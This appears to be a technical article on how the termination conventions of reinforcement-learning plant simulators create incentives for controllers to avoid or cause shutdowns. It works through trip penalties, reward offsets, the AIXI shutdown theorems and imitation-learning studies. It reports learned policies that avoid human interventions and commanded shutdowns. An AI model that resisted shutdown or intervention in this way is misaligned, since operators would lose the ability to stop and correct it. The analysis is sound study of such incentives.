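# How ending training episodes at plant trips gives reinforcement-learning controllers a reason to avoid or seek shutdown

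## Plant trips and training episodes

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to collect higher scores. Engineers use it to train controllers for chemical reactors, electricity grids and fusion devices. They usually work in a simulator because a controller tries actions at random early in its training. Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023), in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, warn that random exploration can cause catastrophic failure in safety-critical systems.

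Many of these simulators end a training episode when the simulated plant trips. A trip is an automatic stop of a plant or unit when a measured quantity, such as a pressure, crosses a safety limit. The learning algorithm then assigns zero value to everything after the stop, which can give the controller an unintended incentive to keep the plant running or to shut it down.

### What stops a plant

The ordinary controller, which engineers call the basic process control system, runs the plant day to day. It reads signals from the process and the operators, and adjusts valves, pumps and heaters so that the plant behaves as they wish. Under the definition in *Basic Process Control System*, from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, it performs no safety function for which even the lowest of the four reliability grades for such functions is claimed.

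Those functions belong to the safety instrumented system, which consists of the sensors, logic and valves that carry out a trip and is separate from the ordinary controller. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* describes the system's main purpose as automatically taking the process to a safe state when it violates conditions set by engineers. These systems have their own international standard, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), which covers them from specification to maintenance.

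In a typical trip, three sensors measure the pressure in a vessel. If at least two readings exceed the limit, a logic unit cuts the power to a valve, and a spring moves the valve to its safe position. Requiring two readings means that one broken sensor cannot stop the plant or prevent a stop. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, recommends these design features and advises against automatic resets unless the plant's engineers can justify them. The logic unit acts without input from any person or from the ordinary controller, although the controller's earlier actions may well have brought the pressure to the limit.

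Failure rates are one reason to keep the control and safety systems separate. For a control system without a safety rating, HSE does not let anyone claim a rate below one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. It assumes that an operator responding to an emergency will typically fail to take the right action one time in ten. The two systems also have different purposes. Companies install process control mainly for economic reasons, according to HSE. Control Global, a trade publication, notes that engineers often configure control functions to keep running after a detected failure, whereas a safety function would bring the plant to a safe state. A reinforcement-learning controller takes over some or all of the ordinary controller's work. HSE's guidance classes any learning system in direct control of a process as novel and asks for an assessment of the risks.

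A commanded shutdown is a stop ordered by an operator or supervisor, whatever the state of the process. The reason may be a worsening fault, but it may equally be that maintenance is due or the product is not selling. The order often goes through the ordinary controller, which on many plants runs the automatic startup and shutdown sequences. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) describes how a chemical plant uses both kinds of stop. Operators call for an orderly shutdown when no corrective action can keep the process within its constraints, and the safety instrumented system trips the plant as a last resort. Both kinds of stop lose production, and accidents are concentrated in shutdowns and startups.

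### The limits of the Tennessee Eastman process

The standard test case for plant control is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant modelled on a real one, which Downs and Vogel published in 1993. Four gases react to form two liquid products, and the reactions give off heat. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator that divides vapour from liquid, a compressor that sends unreacted gas back to the reactor, and a stripper that cleans the product. A controller receives 41 measurements and can adjust 12 settings, mostly valve positions.

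*The revised Tennessee Eastman process simulator as testbed for SPC and DoE* explains that without a controller, the process soon drifts out of its permitted range and shuts down. Even with a working controller, it can shut down if the tuning or the targets are poor. Five quantities can cause the shutdown. The table compares the limits that Alhazmi gives with the normal operating values in *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025). Normal liquid levels are percentages of the level instrument's range, while the level limits apply to the volume of liquid in the vessel.

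| Quantity | Normal operation | The plant trips |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor pressure | 2,705 kPa gauge | at 3,000 kPa gauge |
| Reactor temperature | 120.4 °C | at 175 °C |
| Liquid in the reactor | 75% level | below 2 m³ or above 24 m³ |
| Liquid in the separator | 50% level | below 1 m³ or above 12 m³ |
| Liquid in the stripper | 50% level | below 1 m³ or above 8 m³ |

(Gauge pressure is pressure above that of the surrounding air.) Papers on the Tennessee Eastman process call the limits "interlocks". HSE uses that word only for devices that block a hazardous command before it takes effect. The Tennessee Eastman interlocks stop the plant, so they are trips in the sense used here.

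The most important trip limit is the one on reactor pressure, which is only 11% above the normal value. Larsson, Hestetun and colleagues (2001) report in *Self-optimizing control of a large-scale plant* that the cheapest steady operation holds the reactor at the highest pressure its operating constraints allow. A good controller therefore works near the trip limit by design. In one of Alhazmi's runs, a change in the composition of a feed raised the pressure from normal to the interlock limit in about six hours, while the basic control loops were working as intended.

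The simulated interlock is simpler than a real one. The program checks the limits against the true process state stored in memory, not the noisy measurements sent to the controller, so a faulty reading can't delay or trigger the trip. A real safety instrumented system depends on sensors and valves that can fail.

### Training a controller in a simulator

Reinforcement learning divides the world into a controller, called the agent, and everything it acts on, called the environment. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small reactor. The state is the condition of the plant at one moment, here its temperature and a concentration. An action is a setting the controller can choose, such as more coolant or more feed. The plant then moves to a new state, partly by chance. In the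 example, a high coolant flow lowers the temperature nine times in ten, and otherwise a disturbance cancels the effect. The policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state, and training improves this rule.

After each action, the environment returns a single number called the reward. For the Tennessee Eastman process, Abbas and colleagues defined the reward as minus the sum of the distances between the process variables and their targets, so it is zero when every variable is on target and negative otherwise. Process engineers often leave out the minus sign and minimise the sum, which they call a cost.

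A controller that chased only the next reward would make poor decisions, since a valve that opens now may raise the pressure an hour later. The algorithm therefore aims at the return, the sum of rewards in an episode with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues, 2020) calls a controller with γ near 1 farsighted. How far ahead such a controller looks in clock time depends on the length of a step. The basic control loops in Alhazmi's version of the Tennessee Eastman process act every 36 seconds. With steps of that length and γ = 0.99, a reward one hour away counts for 37% of its full weight, and a reward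 ten hours away counts for almost nothing.

The continuation value of a state is the return the controller can expect from that state if the plant keeps running. It cannot be measured directly from the plant, so many algorithms train a second neural network to estimate it, alongside the network that holds the policy. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained a controller for a fusion device this way, using data from 1,000 copies of the simulator. The finished controller sends voltages to the magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It no longer uses the second network or the reward, so any incentive the reward created remains only in the behavior the policy learned.

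Training proceeds in episodes, each a run in the simulator from a starting state to an end or reset. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software library of the same name, which has two main commands. "Reset" puts the plant in a starting state, and "step" applies an action and returns the next observation and the reward. Once an episode has terminated, the program has to call "reset" before it can take another step.

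### Why the episode ends at a trip

Designers have good practical reasons for ending an episode at a trip, the simplest being that the real plant would stop too. In *Improved Exploring Starts by Kernel Density Estimation-Based State-Space Coverage Acceleration*, Schenke and Wallscheid (2021) assume that when a controller violates a limit, a higher-level safety mechanism triggers an emergency shutdown, which ends the episode and forces a restart.

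Another reason to end an episode at a trip is that the simulator's equations may no longer hold. A simulator describes a plant well in and around normal operation. Past a safety limit, liquid may flood a pipe that should carry gas, or a reaction may run away. A model that leaves out those events will keep producing meaningless numbers, and a controller could still learn from them. Tracey and colleagues mention regions that their plasma simulator models less well, and suggest rewards that steer the controller away from them. Ending the episode is a blunter way to do this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Beyond Baseline Control* (2026), on satellites connected by tethers, uses termination conditions expressly to restrict what the controller explores.

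Ending episodes at trips also saves computing time, because the steps that would have followed a trip can go to a fresh episode. How much this matters depends on the simulator's speed. Even simplified plasma simulators are far slower than the games on which researchers usually test these algorithms, whereas an ordinary laptop processor can simulate 252 hours of Tennessee Eastman operation in under a minute.

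Ending episodes at trips also limits what the controller can learn. Schenke and Wallscheid observe that safety shutdowns leave little data near the limits, where a controller most needs experience. An episode doesn't have to end when the controller crosses a limit. *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of simulated chemical processes, demonstrates applying a penalty and letting the episode continue. *CaT* (2024), on walking robots, cuts off future reward in the learning algorithm's calculations when the robot violates a constraint, but doesn't also reset the simulation, as most simulators do.

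### Termination, truncation and the value of zero

Termination ends an episode when the plant reaches certain states, and the learning algorithm counts all reward after that point as zero. In a plant simulator, termination is usually a trip.

When an episode is truncated, the algorithm treats the end as a pause in data collection and still counts estimated future reward. Truncation normally happens when the run reaches its time limit, even though the plant could have kept running.

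OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, did not clearly separate termination from truncation, according to Towers and colleagues. Newer environments generally do. In *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, a score below a threshold terminates the episode and the time limit truncates it. Alhazmi's plant simulations end at a trip, after 48 hours, or when someone orders a shutdown. Anyone who trained a controller in such a simulation would treat the trip as termination and the 48-hour limit as truncation, but would have to decide how to classify the ordered shutdown, which fits neither definition neatly.

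The theory of reinforcement learning is simplest for processes that never end. To fit an episode that terminates into this theory, theorists add an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and yields a reward of zero at every step. The return from that state is 0 + γ·0 + γ²·0 + …, which is zero for any discount factor γ. Spielberg and colleagues present the absorbing state as a convention that simplifies the notation. Towers and colleagues similarly say that the function marking a state as terminal has no counterpart in the classical description of a decision problem, and that they include it for practical reasons.

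So the zero is a choice, made without estimating what a tripped plant is worth. It is the natural choice for some tasks, such as Schenke and Wallscheid's example of an aircraft that has landed, where there is nothing left to control. But a chemical plant that has tripped stands idle, loses production, goes through a risky restart and then usually runs again for years. The value of that future is zero only by coincidence. Using zero instead of the actual value can make the trip look worse or better than it is, depending on the sign and size of the rewards that continued operation would have brought.

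When a simulator ends the episode at a plant trip and counts all later rewards as zero, what does the controller learn about staying on and shutting down, and did its designers intend it to learn that?

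## How the sign of the reward decides whether tripping pays

### The preference rule

Suppose that a controller can either trip the plant at this step or keep it running. If it trips the plant, it receives the trip payoff, a one-time reward or penalty that the designer attaches to the trip, and the algorithm counts everything afterwards as zero. If it keeps the plant running, it can expect the continuation value. Training shifts the policy towards the action with the higher return, so in that state the controller learns to keep running when

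continuation value > trip payoff

and learns to trip when the trip payoff is higher. If the designer sets no payoff, it is zero, and the sign of the continuation value decides.

The simplest case is a constant reward r at every running step. The continuation value is then V = r + γr + γ²r + …, where everything after the first term equals γ times the whole sum. So V = r + γV, which gives

V = r/(1−γ).

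A controller that receives a constant reward r at each step has a continuation value of r/(1 − γ), which is 100r when γ = 0.99. Tripping ends the episode and removes this value, so a controller that receives +1 a step loses 100 by tripping, while one that receives −1 a step gains 100, even though the two could be running the same plant equally well.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the incentive to prolong an episode "survival bias" and the incentive to end it "termination bias". Survival bias can arise without a penalty. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a policy learned to avoid a human expert's interventions because each one ended the episode, even though interventions carried no negative reward.

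Rewards that measure only error lead to termination bias. The Tennessee Eastman reward of Abbas and colleagues is never positive, so no state can have a continuation value above zero. If a simulator combines such a reward with termination at trips and no penalty, a tripped plant receives zero future reward, which even a perfect controller could only match. Tripping is then never worse than running, and any lasting disturbance makes it better.

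A controller usually cannot trip the plant directly. It has to drive some quantity to its limit, for example by closing a valve until the pressure is high enough, and it receives larger penalties as the error grows. Suppose the reward is −1 per step in normal running and −2 per step during the approach to the limit. With γ = 0.99, tripping still gives a higher return than normal running if the approach takes at most 68 steps, which is about 41 minutes at 36 seconds a step. If the plant takes longer than that to reach the limit, the penalties during the approach outweigh the benefit of ending the episode.

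### How large a trip penalty must be

A penalty for tripping can correct termination bias if it is large enough. Under a constant negative reward r, it must exceed |r|/(1−γ), which is 100 for r = −1 and γ = 0.99. With a penalty of 50, the controller still gets a higher discounted return by tripping immediately (−50) than by running indefinitely (−100).

The threshold also depends on how far ahead the controller looks. With 36-second steps, 100 steps take one hour, so the penalty has to outweigh roughly an hour of running costs. If the designer shortens the step to 3.6 seconds but wants to keep the same one-hour horizon, γ has to rise to about 0.999. The threshold then rises from 100 to 1,000 unless the designer also scales down the reward per step.

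This calculation assumes that the penalty arrives as soon as the controller makes the bad choice, but in a real process it can arrive much later. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that hasn't yet hit a pedestrian but is too close to stop in time. They call a state irrecoverable if no action can prevent a violation, and assume that the violation follows within H steps of entering that state.

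In their formulation, a controller that reaches an unsafe state stays there and pays C at every step forever, which is worth −C/(1−γ) in total. To be sure that the penalty works, they compare the most attractive unsafe choice with the least attractive safe one. The unsafe choice earns the highest possible reward, r_max, for H steps and then pays C forever. The safe choice earns the lowest possible reward, r_min, forever. The safe choice wins if

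C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

The factor γ^H appears because discounting shrinks the distant penalty, while the rewards collected beforehand count almost in full. With rewards between −1 and 0 and γ = 0.99, the total penalty has to exceed 100 if the violation is immediate, 111 if it comes ten steps later, and 273 if it comes an hour later at 36 seconds a step. After six hours, the time the pressure took to reach the interlock limit in one of Alhazmi's runs, the required penalty would be about 41,600. This is a worst-case bound for a process without randomness, so a smaller penalty will often be enough.

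Even when all rewards are positive, a penalty for tripping may be needed if an unsafe choice takes a long time to trip the plant. With a discount factor of 0.99, safe running that earns 1 per step is worth 100 in total. An unsafe choice that earns 1.5 per step until the plant trips is worth more than that if the trip is at least 110 steps away.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a large enough finite penalty always exists, provided that failure follows within a bounded time once it has become unavoidable. The required penalty grows exponentially with the ratio of that time to the controller's planning horizon. In theory, a larger penalty than necessary does no harm, because a controller that never fails never incurs it. However, when Thomas and colleagues raised C in their robot simulations, the robots learned the task more slowly, although they violated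 the safety limits less often.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, work out the threshold for tasks without discounting. In their smallest example, every step costs 1, and the goal is further from the start than an unsafe state that also ends the episode. With no extra penalty, the best policy is to go straight to the unsafe state. It stops being the best policy only when the penalty for entering that state exceeds 2. Their general formula for the trip payoff is

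(R_min − R_max) · D/C,

or R_min if that is lower. R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards per step, and D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode under any policy that eventually ends it. C has a different meaning here from that in the formula of Thomas and colleagues. It is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of a safe end. The less control the policy has, the larger the penalty must be. D and C are hard to measure in a realistic simulator, so the authors' algorithm estimates the penalty during training from the gap between the lowest and highest values it has encountered.

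All these formulas aim for a controller that avoids trips whenever it can, but plant operators may want one that accepts a rare trip in exchange for higher output. Massiani and colleagues show why a penalty is a poor tool for that. In their example, failing gives a reward of 1 and brings a later penalty, and the designer is willing to let the controller choose failure 10% of the time. The best policy always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every frequency of failure scores the same, so the controller has no reason to choose the permitted 10%.

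### Adding a constant to the reward

A reward offset is a constant c added to the reward at every running step. For example, a designer might set the reward to 1 minus the error, rather than the negative of the error, so that good performance scores near 1. The two versions differ only by an offset of 1, so they rank running states in the same order.

Over an episode of T steps, the offset adds c + γc + … + γ^(T−1)c to the return, which is

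c(1−γ^T)/(1−γ).

If every episode has the same length whatever the controller does, adding a constant c to the reward at each step changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it cannot change which policy is best. If the controller can change the episode length T by tripping the plant or avoiding a trip, a positive c favors longer episodes and a negative c favors shorter ones. With c = 1 and a discount factor γ = 0.99, the offset adds 63 to the return of a 100-step episode, 87 for 200 steps, and almost exactly 100 for 4,800 steps, the length of a 48-hour run at 36 seconds a step.

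A controller that has kept the plant running for a few hundred steps still has the same 100 to gain by keeping it on indefinitely. It chooses each action by the return from the present state onwards, which does not depend on how long the plant has already run.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless as long as the designer multiplies the trip payoff by the same number. If the running rewards become ten times larger and the trip penalty stays the same, this has the same effect as cutting the penalty to a tenth.

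Designers of walking robots use the offset deliberately. *HuMBLE* (2026) trains a humanoid robot with a constant positive "survival reward" at each step, with the stated aims of discouraging early termination and keeping the total offset positive. Thomas and colleagues instead removed the usual "alive bonus" from three simulated robots, because it already discouraged falling indirectly and they wanted to test whether their own penalty could do so. Such a bonus suits walking robots, whose episodes normally end only when they fall. In a plant simulator that ends episodes at commanded shutdowns as well as trips, the bonus would also reward the controller for avoiding commanded shutdowns.

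### Gentle and hard running

A plant controller usually decides how close to a limit to operate, as it does with reactor pressure in the Tennessee Eastman process, rather than choosing directly between running and tripping.

Suppose that gentle running earns a reward of 1.0 per step and never trips the plant. Hard running earns 1.5 per step but trips the plant with probability 0.01 at each step, so it lasts 100 steps on average. The discount factor is 0.99, and the value after a trip is 0. Gentle running is worth 1/(1−0.99) = 100. Hard running, whose value we call V, earns 1.5 now and continues to the next step with probability 0.99, where it is again worth V, discounted by 0.99. So V = 1.5 + 0.99 · 0.99 · V, which gives V = 1.5/0.0199, or about 75. Because gentle running is worth more, the controller learns to run gently.

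If we subtract 2 from every running reward, gentle running earns −1 a step and is worth −100, while hard running earns −0.5 a step and is worth −0.5/0.0199, or about −25. The controller now learns to run hard. Hard running is still 0.5 a step better than gentle running and the risk of a trip is the same, but a trip now cuts off future losses instead of future earnings.

The reversal happens while the rewards are still positive. Gentle and hard running are equally good at an offset of about −0.495, where they earn about 0.5 and 1.0 a step respectively. The table adds an offset just beyond that point to the two cases above. Its last column assumes that the controller could trip the plant immediately.

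| Offset | Value of gentle running | Value of hard running | Value of tripping at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 0 |
| −0.6 | 40 | 45 | 0 |
| −2 | −100 | −25 | 0 |

With an offset of −0.6, every running reward is positive and tripping at once is the worst choice, but the controller still prefers the option that will trip the plant within about an hour. Positive rewards therefore stop a controller from tripping the plant on purpose, but do not by themselves make it careful. How careful it is depends on how much reward it would lose in a trip compared with how much it gains by taking the risk. With an offset of −2, tripping immediately is the best choice, and running hard is second best because it leads to a trip sooner than running gently.

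*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a harsher example of the same kind. One action is safe and always earns 1, while the other earns 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything. If each later reward counts half as much as the one before, the safe action is worth 1 and the dangerous one 2/3.

### Rewards that change sign

Plant rewards often combine income from the product with penalties for energy use, wear and deviations from target. The total may be positive in normal operation and negative during an upset. The average reward over a year is then a poor guide to whether the controller will avoid or seek a trip, because its preference depends on the plant's current state.

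In one example, a plant earns +1 a step in normal operation and −2 a step during an upset, with γ = 0.99 and a trip worth 0. The upset lasts N steps, after which the plant returns to normal for good. The continuation value at the start of the upset is 100 · (3γ^N − 2), which is positive for N = 40 and negative for N = 41. At 36 seconds a step, tripping therefore gives a higher return than continuing through any upset longer than about 25 minutes, even though the plant would recover and then earn +1 a step forever. For a two-hour upset, the continuation value is about −160.

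If such upsets come once a month, the plant's average reward is close to +1, and a designer who looked only at the average would expect survival bias. The controller does avoid trips in calm conditions, but a long upset gives it a reason to cause one, just when the plant is closest to its limits and easiest to trip. A higher discount factor would help because the controller would give more weight to the recovery. With γ = 0.999, an upset would have to last about four hours before the controller gained by tripping.

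The continuation value also depends on how good the policy is. Early in training, a controller acts almost at random and may earn negative rewards in states where a skilled controller would earn positive ones. Tripping is then better than continuing with its current policy. If the controller learns to trip quickly, its episodes become short and it collects little experience of normal operation from which to learn a better policy.

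### A theorem about ideal agents

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general form of the rule in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They studied AIXI, Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, which no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler environments more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected return.

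In AIXI's model of the world, the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected return, dying is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with a reward of 0, just as termination is. This zero follows from the missing probability rather than from anything AIXI's designer wrote into the agent.

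Two theorems then describe an agent that knows its environment exactly. If all rewards are zero or positive, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative and such an action is available, the agent takes it. So subtracting 1 from rewards between 0 and 1 can turn death from the worst possible outcome into the best. Martin and colleagues call the result surprising because multiplying every reward by a positive number and adding a constant normally doesn't change an agent's behavior. Here the multiplication still has no effect, but the added constant can change behavior because it shifts every reward except the zero that stands for death.

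The theorems assume bounded rewards and at least one available action whose value is not zero. They also cover only certain death at the next step, so they don't apply to a choice between a safe action and a slightly risky one. The comparison of gentle and hard running above shows that an agent with positive rewards may well prefer the risk.

The same paper also finds that AIXI, which has to learn what its environment is like, estimates a chance of dying on the path it actually follows that falls towards zero, whatever the true risk. This happens because each step it survives counts as evidence that the environment is safe, and it can never observe its own death. A plant controller in a simulator doesn't have this problem, because the simulator resets after every trip and so trips appear in the training data like any other event.

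Martin and colleagues suggest that the reward range could serve as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would shut itself down as soon as it was competent enough to do so, instead of making itself more powerful. They call the idea tentative and point out that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous.

Wyeth and Hutter later questioned the interpretation behind the theorems. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability in AIXI's model matches a real chance of death, and they find it just as natural to interpret it as ignorance about what comes next. Under the decision rule they examine, the agent assumes the worst about whatever it cannot predict. If rewards run from 0 upwards, the worst is an endless series of zeros, and the agent behaves as before. If rewards are negative, the worst is an endless series of the lowest reward, so the agent no longer treats the unknown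 as an escape from negative rewards. This dispute concerns AIXI and doesn't affect plant simulators, because a simulator that terminates at a trip does end the episode.

### Experiments in imitation learning

The clearest experiments on the two biases date from 2018 to 2021 and come from imitation learning, in which a controller learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of from a reward written by a designer. These studies examined generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that each action came from the expert. The controller receives a higher reward for actions with a higher D.

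Researchers used different formulas to turn D into a reward. Two of them, −log(1−D) and log(D), rise with D, so both reward the controller for looking more like the expert. But −log(1−D) is always positive and log(D) is always negative, and most programs gave the end of an episode a value of zero by default.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows the consequences in a three-state task. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A well-trained discriminator with the positive formula gives these two steps rewards of about 0.3 and 0.48, so the expert's return is 0.77 with γ = 0.99. Another controller reaches the second state, steps back once to the first, and then repeats the expert's path. It earns nothing for the step back but collects the 0.3 a second time, so delaying the goal raises its return to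 1.06.

The same paper tests survival bias alone. With the discriminator's output fixed at 0.5 for every action, the controller received the same positive reward at each step, zero once the episode ended, and no information about the expert. The test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Hopper learned to stay on its feet and even make some progress. It scored around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's score and better than a controller trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

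The same bias affected a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of three blocks in as few steps as possible. Although it had 600 human demonstrations to learn from, the arm failed completely with the positive formula and the usual zero.

Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by no longer treating the end of an episode as worth zero. They added an explicit absorbing state to the data, marked by an extra input, and used the discriminator to assign it a reward as for any other state. If that reward is r_a, the value of having ended is γr_a/(1−γ), which can be positive or negative depending on how the expert's episodes end. Training was much less stable when they inserted this formula directly, so they had the algorithm learn the value step by step. With the change, the arm quickly learned to reach the blocks.

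A single reward for the absorbing state has a weakness when episodes can end in more than one way. Jena and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds. Only success ends an episode in Empty and DoorKey, but failure can also end one in the other three. GoToDoor ends when the controller opens any of four doors, though only the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends when the controller opens the blue door, even if it has not opened the red one first as it should. DistShift ends at the goal or in lava. The table gives the share of 60 trials that succeeded, with 20 trials for each of three training runs.

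| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant negative, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With positive rewards, the controllers almost never finished, and episodes ran to the time limit. The paper derives a threshold for this behavior by assuming an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and nothing for any other. Under that assumption, a controller gains by looping just before the goal whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.618, as it nearly always is in practice.

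A constant negative reward carries no information about the task, yet a controller trained on it solved Empty every time, because the only way to stop the penalty was to reach the goal. In GoToDoor, the same reward made the controller head for the nearest door, whatever its color. Training with the learned reward for the absorbing state did no better there than choosing at random among the four doors, because that reward could make ending the episode attractive but could not distinguish one ending from another. A plant simulator would pose the same difficulty if its episodes could end in a trip, a commanded shutdown or a completed batch.

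Jena and colleagues proposed a "neutral" reward, log(D) − log(1−D), which is positive when the discriminator classifies the action as the expert's and negative otherwise. The positive and negative rewards from looping then cancel out, and stopping early forfeits rewards the controller could still have collected. The neutral reward had the best results in all five worlds, though these are tiny environments with only three training runs each. They also compared it with their own modified version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic.

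*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turns the effect into a diagnostic test. Its two tasks each have three states and last at most ten steps. The controller can move back and forth between two of the states until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one task, so the controller should keep going, and −1 in the other, so it should end the episode as soon as it can. The controller doesn't see these rewards and has to infer what to do from demonstrations.

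The researchers ran three published implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning on both tasks, with 15 training runs each. Two implementations matched the expert when the right choice was to carry on but did worse than random when it was to stop. The third showed the opposite pattern. Although all three nominally implement the same algorithm, anyone who tested them on only one task would have judged some excellent and others useless.

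Two larger studies tested the proposed remedies in 2021. In one of them, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten robot tasks. In five of the tasks, episodes vary in length and better behavior makes them longer. The always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives on those five, but its advantage disappeared when an explicit absorbing state was added. This suggests that much of its earlier success came from survival bias rather than imitation. Orsini and colleagues concluded that an explicit absorbing state is crucial when episodes vary in length.

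*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on six robot tasks, with scores scaled so that the expert's performance is 1. On the walking robots Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, the neutral reward scored between −0.004 and 0.014, while the always-positive formula scored above 1 on all three. The neutral reward's scores on these robots matched those of the always-negative formula to three decimal places. On HalfCheetah, where the robot cannot end the episode early, both matched the expert.

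Kostrikov and colleagues had already offered an explanation for this kind of failure. Early in training, a discriminator can easily distinguish an untrained robot's behavior from an expert's, so a reward that could take either sign is negative almost everywhere. Falling over ends the episode and stops the negative rewards, so the robot learns to fall before it learns to walk.

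## How training code turns a trip into lost reward

### The learning target

The zero after a trip enters training through one line of code. Let V(s) be the neural network's estimate of the continuation value of a state s. After each step in the simulator, the program computes a second estimate that takes the outcome of the step into account. This is the learning target, and the program adjusts the network to bring V(s) closer to it. The formula is

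y = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′).

Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the state after the step. The termination flag d is 1 if the step terminated the episode and 0 otherwise.

To compute the target, the program feeds s′ to the network to get V(s′), an estimate of all the rewards still to come. Using this estimate in place of rewards the program has not observed is called bootstrapping. The program then multiplies V(s′) by 1 − d, which leaves the estimate unchanged if d is 0 and makes it zero if d is 1. It multiplies the result by γ, because those rewards begin one step later, and adds r. If the designer has set a trip payoff, it is part of r and counts in full whether d is 0 or 1.

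Suppose a controller receives a reward of +1 per step and γ = 0.99. The reactor pressure is high, but the plant usually recovers from such a state, so V(s) = 95. This time the controller closes a valve and the pressure crosses the limit. The network gives the new state a value of 90. If the simulator marks the step as a termination, the target is 1 + 0.99 · 0 · 90 = 1. If it marks the same step as a truncation, the target is 1 + 0.99 · 1 · 90 = 90.1.

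Many algorithms make an action more likely when its target is above V(s) and less likely when the target is below. With V(s) at 95, they reduce the probability of closing the valve far more for a target of 1 than for a target of 90.1. The table also shows the same trip with a reward of −1 per step, with and without a penalty of 50.

| Running reward | Trip payoff | V(s) | V(s′) | Target if terminated | Target if truncated |
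|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 95 | 90 | 1 | 90.1 |
| −1 | 0 | −95 | −100 | −1 | −100 |
| −1 | −50 | −95 | −100 | −51 | −150 |

With a running reward of −1, the termination flag makes the trip look far better than carrying on, which is an example of termination bias. The penalty of 50 doesn't correct this, because −51 for the trip is still higher than −95 for carrying on. Under truncation, the trip looks slightly worse than expected even without a penalty.

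Only the last step carries the flag, but the flag also lowers the values of earlier states. Once V(s) has fallen to about 1, it serves as V(s′) in the target for the previous step, which becomes 1 + 0.99 · 1 = 1.99. The target for the step before that is 2.97, and so on. If the trip is already unavoidable 100 steps before the end, the state at that point has a value of 63 instead of 100. The controller therefore learns to avoid states that lead to a trip as well as the trip itself.

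The value of 90 for the tripped state is poorly supported. The simulation never continues from that state, so the program never computes a target for it, and the network has to extrapolate from states just inside the limit. Truncating at a trip therefore gives a stopped plant roughly the same value as a running one.

### Time limits marked as terminations

The flag can also distort training when the plant is running well. Most training runs have a time limit so that the simulator can start again from a different state. If the program sets d to 1 when the time runs out, it counts no future reward from that point, even though the plant is healthy.

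*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a common mistake and gives the correction. The target should be r alone only when the environment itself ends the episode, and r + γV(s′) at a time limit, as at any other step.

The mistake matters because the controller usually can't see the clock. The same steady state gets a target of 100 in the middle of a run and a target of 1 at the end, and the network settles on an average. To a controller in steady operation, a limit of T steps looks like a chance of 1/T at each step of losing everything, so a constant reward r is worth

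r / (1 − γ(1 − 1/T))

instead of r/(1 − γ). With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, the estimate drops from 100 to 98 for runs of 4,800 steps, and to 67 for runs of 200 steps. With γ = 0.999 it drops from 1,000 to 828 even for the longer runs. Short runs and farsighted controllers therefore suffer most. When rewards are positive, the controller underestimates what it would lose in a trip.

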